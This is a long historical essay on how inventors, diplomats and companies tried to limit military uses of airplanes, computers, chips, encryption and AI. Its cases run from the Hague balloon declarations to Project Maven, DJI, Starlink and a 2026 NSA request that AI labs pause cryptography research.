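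The Wrights also did not foresee how the airplanes they were selling would be used. In a 1909 interview reproduced in the Smithsonian's *Flight's Future*, Wilbur predicted that the "airship", a word that people then also used for airplanes, would "always be a special messenger, never a load-carrier". He added that the machine's eventual use was probably what people could least predict. Two years later an Italian airman dropped bombs on targets near Tripoli, and by 1928 air forces had bombs weighing up to 4,000 pounds.

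### The forecast that airplanes would prevent war

On 21 June 1917 Orville Wright wrote to C. M. Hitchcock that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars "practically impossible". They reasoned that airplanes would prevent any government from winning by a surprise attack, and that no country would go to war with another of equal size if it could win only by wearing its enemy out. The French Peace Society had given them medals for the invention, which Orville took as a sign that others agreed.

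Orville believed that the first half of this had come true. He wrote that each side in the First World War knew exactly what the other was doing, and that the airplane had kept either from winning. But the prospect of a long war of exhaustion had not stopped governments from starting one. His remedy was more airplanes. Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks* (1917) describes a 1 July article reporting his prediction that an American fleet of that size would end the war. American factories went on to produce about 12,000 a year, and the war lasted until November 1918. By 1946 he was wondering whether even the airplane and the atomic bomb together could end wars.

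How firmly the brothers held this view in 1905 is unclear. Orville was looking back twelve years, and in the letters of June 1905 it was Chanute who brought up peace. If they did believe that airplanes would prevent war, that would help explain why they offered the machine to several armies without conditions, since they would have had little reason to restrict who bought it. Like Haber's defence of gas as a humane weapon, this view presented a military sale or service as a contribution to peace.

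### Two bans on bombing from balloons

Diplomats tried to limit air warfare before the airplane was invented. At the Hague conference of 1899, which also produced the gas declaration, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by any similar means". Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal history based partly on the conference records, argues that delegates accepted a ban because they thought they were giving up nothing. Balloons drifted with the wind, and when Austria tried to bomb Venice with small ones in 1849, many were blown back over the Austrian lines.

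A sub-commission approved the permanent version of the ban. Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, then argued that the delegates had no experience of the weapons they were proposing to prohibit forever. He said that bombs from a drifting balloon would probably hit bystanders and do the user no good, but a steerable aircraft might one day strike a decisive point and so reduce the destruction elsewhere. He proposed a five-year ban instead. The Russian delegate wanted at least ten years but gave way so that the vote would be unanimous. Royse suspects that Russia also had a practical motive, because its own steerable airship had failed while other countries were making progress.

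The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to a note with the text in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. The Wrights made their longest flight of that year a month later. No army had bombed anyone from the air while the ban was in force, but the ban was not the reason. It did not apply to Britain's war against the Boers. It did apply between Russia and Japan in 1904–05, but both had only balloons without engines, which they tethered and used for observation.

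By the second Hague conference in 1907, France and Germany had steerable airships, and France had successfully tested bombing from the air. Royse finds that governments now mostly voted according to their air strength. France, the leading air power, opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had a huge navy and hardly any airships, supported it. So did most small states, although the French delegate Paul d'Estournelles de Constant argued that aircraft would help weak countries defend themselves against strong ones. A French peace campaigner replied that airplanes would still cost millions and the country with the biggest budget would still win. Germany said it would agree if every other great power did, which one German jurist called a diplomatic refusal.

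Of the 44 states, 27 adopted the new declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. The declaration was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

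Two other clauses made the declaration almost useless. It applied only in a war between states that had accepted it and, like the gas declaration, it lapsed as soon as an outsider joined either side. Each government had good reason to want this protection, since otherwise an enemy outside the agreement could bomb a country that was barred from replying in kind. But it also made the ban less likely to apply as more countries joined a war. If the countries in a war were chosen at random from the 44, the chance that all of them had accepted the ban would be 37% for two countries, 13% for four and about 1% for eight. The real odds were worse, because most of the great powers had not accepted it. In 1914 Germany, France and Russia were all fighting within days, and the declaration never restrained anyone.

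The US Army still printed the rule in its 1940 field manual, with a comment that it did not restrict attacks on armed forces or defended places. In May 1942 the War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". This changed very little, because Germany, Italy and Japan had never accepted the declaration, so it did not apply to the war. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the United States and China are both still parties, so the ban could in theory apply to a war between only those two.

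### Airliners and the limits on German air power

After the First World War, the victors had far more control over German aviation than any inventor could have had. Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles, reproduced in Wargaming Miscellany (2019), prohibited Germany from having any military or naval air force, though it could keep up to a hundred unarmed seaplanes until October 1919 to search for mines. The next article gave Germany two months to demobilise its airmen.

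The treaty did not at first restrict civil aviation. The Allies extended the limits to it in May 1921, and in response Dornier moved to Italy and Junkers to Russia and Sweden, according to a history by THF Berlin, the site of the former Tempelhof airport. The Allies also had to define a civil airplane. Their rules, described in a July 1922 report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, required Germany to declare its aircraft factories and register every machine, pilot and pupil. Germany could stock only the engines and parts that civil airplanes strictly needed. Even so, the French air minister thought Germany could soon build 5,000 to 20,000 commercial airplanes, and he admitted that German production in neutral countries was a delicate problem.

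The restrictions on civil aviation ended in May 1926. By 1928 the German airline Lufthansa flew more miles and carried more passengers than all other European airlines combined, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Junkers Ju 52 became its main airliner, and German crews later flew a bomber version in the Spanish Civil War. The RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe* records that Germany's new air force already had over 1,800 aircraft and 20,000 personnel when it was publicly announced in 1935.

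Germany had no large air force for about fourteen years, and it probably would have had one without the treaty's ban. But the Allies could not stop it from keeping the designers, factories and pilots an air force needs, short of forbidding Germans to fly at all, so Germany could rearm quickly once Hitler's government decided to ignore the treaty.

### The plan to put airlines under the League of Nations

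Civil aviation was an even bigger obstacle to general disarmament. In an introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy imagined every country sinking its warships and combat planes in the middle of the Atlantic. The country with the most merchant ships would then rule the sea, and the one with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air. A ban on bombers would therefore have favoured the countries with the most airliners.

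Some internationalists concluded that states would have to give up both bombers and large airliners. A summary of a history of these ideas from Cambridge University Press (2021) describes proposals, especially around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, to hand these aircraft to the League of Nations, which would run its own air force and airline. Countries would keep only light aircraft. *World police for world peace* (2009) notes that some people welcomed an international air force as the beginning of a world state and others feared it for the same reason.

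The French war minister, André Tardieu, presented a version of the plan at Geneva that would have put civil aviation under international control and created an international police force. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in French archives for a contemporary's view that those who drew up the plan "did not mean to disarm at all". According to Scovill's thesis on the British Air Ministry, the ministry's leaders feared that abolishing military aircraft would strengthen countries with larger commercial fleets than Britain's, and that France would have too much influence over an international airline. In June 1935 Anthony Eden told Parliament that reviving the plan would serve no useful purpose until governments reached a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935).

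Vaynman and Volpe count military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, but few of the delegates at Geneva would have agreed. A big airliner of 1932 could carry a useful load of bombs, and neighbouring countries cared about how quickly someone could fit the bomb racks. Purpose-built bombers later became much better than converted airliners, so the fear may have been exaggerated even then. But it was enough to end the negotiations over aircraft, which already had little chance in a conference where France and Germany could not agree on armies.

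### The Hague rules of 1923

In the winter of 1922–23 a commission of jurists from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands drafted rules that accepted that armies would use aircraft but limited what they could bomb. Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed bombing only of a "military objective", meaning something whose destruction would give the attacker an obvious military advantage. It listed what counted, such as troops, depots and important arms factories. Away from the fighting on land, crews could not bomb even these targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. The full text is in lagen.nu's *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923* (1923).

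Civil aviation also complicated these rules, though less than it did the bans. The rules allowed only marked military aircraft with military crews to fight, but Article 9 let a country at war convert its civil aircraft within its own territory. So a government could paint new markings on an airliner, change its crew and send it out as a lawful bomber.

Poor aim was the greater difficulty. Royse reports that in peacetime trials bombs fell up to 200 yards from the target, and that a 4,000-pound bomb endangered people across a circle 2,400 feet wide. Since most factories and railway stations are in towns, a strict reading of Article 24 would have ruled out most bombing behind the front. Countries with strong air forces did not want to accept that. A British minister told Parliament that the powers had been unable to agree and that Britain had taken no steps to ratify the rules (Hansard 1930).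 No other government ratified them either.

### What the inventors and diplomats changed

The Wrights and the diplomats had some effect on when armies began fighting from the air, but not on whether they did. The Wrights' secrecy and prices probably delayed the first military airplanes by a couple of years, and the Treaty of Versailles delayed a German air force by more than a decade. No one has identified any delay caused by the balloon declarations.

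The Wrights wanted to give their own country the first chance at the airplane. The United States signed first, by three weeks, but the advantage did not last. When it entered the First World War in 1917, its pilots at the front flew mostly French and British machines. The brothers negotiated hard over price, trials and patents but do not seem to have asked any government to limit what it did with the airplane. They had the most bargaining power in 1905, when nobody was bombing from the air and such a condition would have seemed pointless.

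One objection to this verdict is that it focuses on the failed bans on aircraft and overlooks rules about targets, which survived. The 1907 conference extended a rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by any means whatsoever", a phrase meant to include aircraft. The draft of 1923 was never ratified, but its idea of a military objective survived, and in 1977 a protocol to the Geneva Conventions made a similar test binding on the states that joined it. Such rules also avoid the problem that defeated the interwar plans, because they can protect a hospital without requiring anyone to tell an airliner from a bomber.

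This point is fair about law but weaker about the conduct of war. According to the US Army's 1940 manual, the rule on undefended towns already did most of what the balloon declaration was meant to do, yet five years later American bombers burned down much of Tokyo. Britain had begun policing Iraq from the air in October 1922, two months before the jurists met, and their draft did not stop it. The binding version came more than thirty years after the Second World War, when air forces could aim far better and so had less to lose by accepting it. This timing fits Royse's claim that no power has ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. But the claim is hard to refute, because he tends to treat weapons that states gave up as not very effective.

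In a letter of August 1917, which Mayday Magazine quotes, Orville Wright wrote that he had "never been a strong advocate of bombing from aeroplanes" and did not want the Allies to copy Germany in bombing civilians where there was no military advantage to gain. His position was close to the jurists' later test. But he had already sold his company, and the owners of the thousands of military airplanes in Europe did not need his permission to use them.

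## Computing and cryptography: when the military is the first customer

### Who paid for the first computers

Unlike the Wrights, who built their airplane with their own money and then spent three years trying to sell it to an army, the builders of the first American computers had military funding from the start. In 1943 the US Army wanted artillery firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim, faster than people could calculate them. It paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a room-sized machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. According to Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), ENIAC was the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. It cost the Army a little under half a million dollars.

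Without military support, the digital electronic computer would probably have arrived some years later. Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard, told Nextgov that it would not exist without American government support, which is probably too strong. John Atanasoff built an electronic calculating machine at Iowa State College before ENIAC, with only small grants, and British codebreakers had electronic machines by early 1944. But Atanasoff's machine solved only one kind of problem and never worked reliably, and the British machines were also military. Federal money paid for most of the early digital computers in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

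ENIAC's chief designers, John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, had little influence over its use. Mauchly became interested in computing because he wanted to forecast the weather. The machine was not ready until the end of 1945, after the war, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The two men also lost control of their ideas. In June 1945 Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer on the project, circulated a paper by the mathematician John von Neumann describing ENIAC's planned successor. Army lawyers later decided that this counted as publication, so it was too late to patent the design. Laboratories in several countries built computers based on the design.

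The Air Force spent far more on SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computer network that collected radar reports and guided fighters towards Soviet bombers. Estimates of its total cost range from $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM built the computers and earned about $500 million from them in the 1950s, and the National Research Council credits SAGE with a significant boost to early mainframes. Air defence required machines that responded at once and ran day and night, so engineers developed reliable magnetic memory, display screens and data links over telephone lines. IBM then applied much of what it had learned to an airline booking system.

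Engineers also influenced the military. SAGE's computers grew out of Whirlwind, which Jay Forrester's group at MIT had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy. In 1948, when the Navy was losing patience with Whirlwind's cost, the group drew up a fifteen-year, $2 billion plan for computers throughout the armed forces. The historian Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that engineers like Forrester taught officers what to want from computers, which would mean that they shaped military use by expanding it.

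### Chips for missiles and the moon

Private companies developed the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce designed a more practical version at Fairchild the next year. Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a short history of their first uses. Military and aerospace buyers bought them anyway because they were small and used little power. A demonstration computer built for the Air Force in 1961 used 587 chips in place of 8,500 transistors and other components.

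Two decisions moved chips into large-scale production, according to FedTech's *how government helped spur microchip industry* (2018). In 1962 NASA announced that a prototype of the Apollo guidance computer would use them, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The table shows American chip shipments, using the economist Richard Nelson's figures as reproduced on the website History of Computer Communications.

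| Year | Total shipments ($ millions) | To the federal government ($ millions) | To everyone else ($ millions) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases included NASA's, so the military share was smaller, but it is hard to say by how much. FedTech reports that NASA was buying 60% of American production by the mid-1960s. According to one Computer History Museum page, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965, but according to another, Apollo led through that year.

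Government orders mainly affected how soon chips became cheap enough for other customers. Many components had once cost more than $100, according to Electronics World's *integrated circuit industry* (1965), and by 1965 industrial buyers could get some for a dollar. The orders did not give the Air Force control over what the industry made next. Noyce turned down most military research contracts because he wanted Fairchild to choose its own projects, but he was happy to sell the military the results.

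Chipmakers had almost no chance to set conditions on military use. In 1962, a company that refused government work would have had no other customers. By 1968 it could have survived on civilian sales, but refusing would have achieved very little, because Electronics World had already counted about 24 firms in the market in 1964. If each firm had an 80% chance of refusing, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all 24 would refuse would be about half of one percent. Western governments restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc, but their own arms makers could buy whatever they wanted.

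### Wiener's letter

Individual scientists could refuse more easily than companies that depended on military orders. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had worked during the war on predicting an aircraft's path so that gunners could aim ahead of it. In late 1946 a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

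Wiener knew he was withholding very little. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the researcher to request it from the government. It came out as a book in 1949, and the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had independently published much of the same theory in 1941. American missile development went ahead, and there is no evidence that Wiener's refusal delayed it. The armed forces did lose whatever he might have invented for them later, a loss nobody can measure.

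His letter gave later scientists an example to follow, but he had no organisation behind him, unlike the thousands of Google employees who protested before the company withdrew from the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018.

### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a software engineer, had advised the Navy for years and had no general objection to military work. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. He resigned that June, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day, and set out his reasons in eight short essays, which *American Scientist* published that autumn. He argued that nobody could ever trust the shield's software.

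His argument began with how engineers come to trust what they build. A slightly heavier truck puts slightly more strain on a bridge, so engineers can test a few loads and infer how the bridge will behave under those in between. Software has no such continuity, because a single wrong symbol can make a program fail completely. Testing every case is also impossible, since a program with only 100 independent yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰.

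Programmers make large systems reliable by letting people use them and then correcting the errors that appear. The shield could not be tested this way, since nobody could stage a full nuclear attack. Its programmers would not know exactly what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy would be destroying parts of the system while it ran. The battle would end too quickly for anyone to fix a mistake. Parnas concluded that even a shield that happened to work would be of little use. The United States could not be sure enough of it to give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles in case it worked.

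The rest of the panel disagreed. Its members accepted that the software was an extremely hard problem but thought designers could solve it by dividing the shield into parts that could fight independently. Parnas answered that the parts would still have to work together. Other supporters of the plan pointed to the telephone network, a huge computerised system that rarely failed. The comparison was weak because engineers had improved the network through years of daily use, and it had not had to work under nuclear attack.

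In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment came close to Parnas's view, warning of a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The government kept funding the project, spending a total of about $30 billion by 1993, but never built the full shield. The cost, the immaturity of the lasers and the end of the Cold War explain this at least as well as the software problems do. Parnas may have helped to make Congress more sceptical, but his resignation was probably not decisive.

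Parnas's refusal was harder for the military to ignore than Wiener's. Officers who did not share Wiener's values could disregard him without answering. But even a general with no moral doubts about a missile shield has reason to care whether it works, and Congress could ask other experts to check what Parnas had written. However, a technical objection is less durable than a moral one, because the natural response is to pay for more research, and the objection no longer holds if the research succeeds. Someone who thinks a weapon is wrong but argues only that it is unreliable could then have no argument left. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons has the same limit, which he accepted by offering to help make them reliable.

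### Public-key cryptography

In cryptography, civilian originators wanted to spread a capability that the state wanted to restrict. Vermeer recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) that until the 1970s, the US government made and used encryption products, and hardly anyone else needed them. This suited the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Foreign armies and embassies are much easier to spy on if they don't have good encryption.

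Older ciphers use the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so the two sides have to exchange the key safely before they can write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way round this, called public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the secret key will open it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, now known as RSA.

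In RSA, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with another number, *e*. The recipient also keeps a secret number, *d*, chosen so that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). To send a message *m*, which is also a number, the sender calculates *m*ᵉ, divides it by *n* and transmits the remainder, *c*. The recipient then calculates *c*ᵈ and divides it by *n*, and the remainder is *m*.

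Suppose *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, so that *n* is 33, and let *e* be 3 and *d* be 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who could split *n* into *p* and *q* could work out *d*. That is easy for 33, but in real use *n* has hundreds of digits, and the method's security depends on how hard that number is to split.

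Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the same ideas between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. Their secrecy gave them a lead of only a few years, because the researchers at Stanford and MIT made the same discoveries independently.

### The NSA's attempts to limit publication

The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, had funded the academics who invented public-key cryptography. According to Vermeer, the NSA tried and failed to get the foundation to stop funding such research. The NSA then turned to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict exports of weapons and technical information about them. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on cryptography would break these rules. Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA, although the employee wrote as a private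 member of the institute. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented his students' papers himself.

The press portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried persuasion and began talks with universities. Academics came to accept that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research, within limits. Under the scheme that followed, authors could send the NSA their papers before publication but were free to ignore its requests. Vermeer credits the controls' early success to this consensus. That success was limited because the most important ideas were already in print.

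### PGP and the limits on key length

Encryption products remained under tighter control because the law classed them as munitions. Companies generally could not export strong encryption unless they arranged for "key escrow", which means setting aside a spare key for the authorities. The government measured strength by key length in bits. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try.

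| Key length | Possible keys | General US rule for mass-market exports | Publicly known attack by trying every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | Allowed from 1992 | 1997: 3.5 hours on about 250 university computers |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | Allowed from late 1996 with a plan for key recovery, and without one from 1998 | 1998: 56 hours on a machine that cost under $250,000 |
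| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Allowed from 2000 after a government review | None |

A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would take about 18 hours to try all 56-bit keys and about ten billion billion years to try all 128-bit keys. The limit on key length therefore determined whether a spy agency could break a message by brute force.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a home computer use RSA. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules covered software but not books, so PGP's supporters printed the source code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a newer version to rebuild the program.

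### Why the export controls failed

The controls began to fail when researchers published the mathematics. A competent foreign programmer could then write strong encryption without importing anything, and no government could withhold a published method the way the Song had tried to withhold saltpetre. MIT also published RSA before applying for a patent, which ruled out patents in most other countries. Foreign firms could therefore use the method free, while American firms had to pay for a licence.

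The web then created a mass market for encryption. Banks, shops and hospitals wanted to send private information over the internet, so encryption became an ordinary part of commercial software. Selling one product at home and a weaker one abroad was a nuisance for companies and customers. Netscape offered a 128-bit browser to people who could show that they were in the United States and a 40-bit one to everyone else. Many Americans took the weaker version because it was less trouble, so the export rules reduced security at home as well as abroad.

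Meanwhile computers were getting faster, and by 1997 a graduate student could break the strongest encryption that most American companies were free to export. Foreign customers had little reason to buy it. A 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Vermeer finds some evidence that American software companies lost significant market share to foreign firms without the same restrictions.

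In 1993 the government proposed a compromise called key escrow. Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two federal agencies would hold spare keys. Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip, since customers could get encryption elsewhere without built-in access for the FBI.

By then the government was also losing political and legal support. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included former national security officials concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, because it considered source code a form of speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits, allowing companies to export retail products with keys of any length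 after a single review.

The controls did have some effect before that. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users, who were probably the people who worried the NSA most, could still get it. The delay may still have helped the NSA, since it also monitors many people who take few precautions. But the weak export ciphers remained an option in technical standards for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using them.

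### The NSA's request to AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the NSA again asked civilian researchers to hold back, this time from code-breaking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

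On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). The NSA and two other government bodies said in a statement that the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

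Accounts differ on what the companies did. Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed an argument by the cryptographer Shafi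 Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts caution about disclosing a dangerous finding but opposes slowing the search for one, because people come to trust ciphers that survive attempts to break them.

Geo News reports that the NSA was considering going further, with rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on.

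The history of PGP supports Soghoian, but the comparison is imperfect. Zimmermann needed only published ideas and a home computer. The 2026 work required unreleased AI models and a lot of computing power, which few companies had, so a pause by three of them could delay much of it. The NSA was also trying to act before publication, whereas the export controls of the 1990s applied to methods that anyone could look up.

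Even so, the pause will probably lose its purpose if it lasts long. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working during the pause, they could have closed about two-thirds of that gap, although a general lead in AI need not match the lead in code-breaking. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could find them too. The public statements may even have helped rivals. Like the news that the Wrights had flown, they showed that the search was worth making, and by ruling out the post-quantum standards they narrowed where to look.

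OpenAI and Anthropic announced no limits on how the NSA could use the weaknesses they had reported. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so the findings may help it read foreign messages, much as ICI's samples helped Porton Down develop VX. The companies may have more influence over how long the weaknesses stay useful. They joined the government in urging everyone to replace the vulnerable systems and plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

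### What the makers of computers and codes changed

None of the people who built computers or chips is known to have prevented a military use, and most of them did not try. Parnas has the best claim to have contributed to preventing one, but even his claim is weak. Computers and cheap chips probably arrived several years earlier because of the military.

The cryptographers had a large effect on who could use strong encryption, because spreading a capability is much easier than withholding it. Only one person has to publish, so if ten researchers each have an independent 80% chance of keeping a discovery quiet, the chance that at least one publishes it is 89%. The ease of spreading encryption also meant that the cryptographers could not choose its users. Zimmermann wanted PGP to protect dissidents and political campaigners, but he could not keep it from a hostile army or a criminal gang.

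The cryptographers also got most of what they wanted on the terms of use. The US government wanted a spare key to encryption products, but most went on sale without one. The government delayed the widespread use of strong encryption, probably by several years, but eventually gave up most of its limits on strength. By then the American military was using the cryptographers' work itself. In 1987 the NSA introduced a secure telephone that relied on public-key methods, ten years after one of its employees had warned engineers against discussing cryptography at a public meeting.

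## What happened when companies restricted military customers

A company that supplies an army can end a contract, stop shipments or switch off a service, whereas nobody can withdraw a cipher once it is published. Between 2018 and 2026, Google, the drone maker DJI, SpaceX and Microsoft each did at least one of these things to an armed force. In each case it is possible to trace what the customer did next and roughly how long it took to replace what it had lost.

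### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. The Pentagon quietly gave Google a Maven contract that other large technology companies had also wanted, according to The Intercept (2019). After news of the contract came out in March 2018, several Google employees resigned. In April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

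On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. It was unclear how much Google had promised. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that an email among the protesters quoted the head of Google's cloud business as saying that it "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". The Intercept's sources said that Google had not committed to giving up other military AI work.

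The Pentagon therefore had nine months' notice, and it had other contractors. By December 2019 Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, had taken up the work, according to AI News (2019). Any gap after Google's departure thus lasted nine months at most. The programme became one of the US military's main AI systems and later incorporated Claude. Losing Google's engineers may have made it worse for a while, but nobody outside the programme can tell. As expected from the earlier arithmetic on suppliers, one refusal among several capable firms did not block the use.

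The protest had a larger effect on Google itself, which published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped this pledge less than seven years later, in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people signed a letter against the deal, in a company that had roughly doubled in size since 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened the staff's bargaining position.

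### DJI's drones in Ukraine

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest maker of consumer drones. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies were flying its small quadcopters. In March the Ukrainian government asked DJI to ground those Russia was using, according to Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022). DJI replied that it could not switch off individual drones. It could issue a software update to create a no-fly zone over Ukraine, but this would also have grounded Ukraine's drones, and would not have affected drones whose owners had not installed the update.

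On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions" (DJI, 2022). Its motives are uncertain. It told reporters that the decision was a statement about its principles (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*), but a spokesperson also mentioned China's export control law to Caixin. A week earlier DJI had condemned attempts to attach weapons to its drones (ZDNet, *DJI temporarily suspends operations in Russia and Ukraine*).

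Nobody has a reliable count of how many DJI drones either army used after that, but partial figures suggest a great many. *The New York Times* reported in March 2023 that Russian customs records showed more than $12 million worth of drones and parts arriving from China in the year after the invasion, some of them made by DJI. That would buy 6,000 good quadcopters at about $2,000 each, but the total includes parts and other brands, and leaves out anything that soldiers or volunteers carried in from third countries. Later in 2023, Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said his country was buying about 60% of the world's supply of DJI's Mavic model. His claim is hard to check, but it would mean far larger numbers.

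Neither army had to replace DJI, because both could get its products from someone else. A Ukrainian volunteer could buy a Mavic in a Polish shop and drive it across the border. The suspension may have raised prices or slowed deliveries, but the available figures are too rough to tell.

### SpaceX's limits on Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army began using it in 2022 to communicate, direct drones and aim artillery, and by early 2023 it had no viable alternative, according to Fortune (2023). SpaceX can limit the service by location, by account or by how fast a terminal is moving.

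Two of the earliest reported limits on Starlink date from September 2022. In one, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, then issued a correction saying there had been none. Fortune's *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (2023) shows how quickly the refusal raised doubts about relying on Musk in a war.

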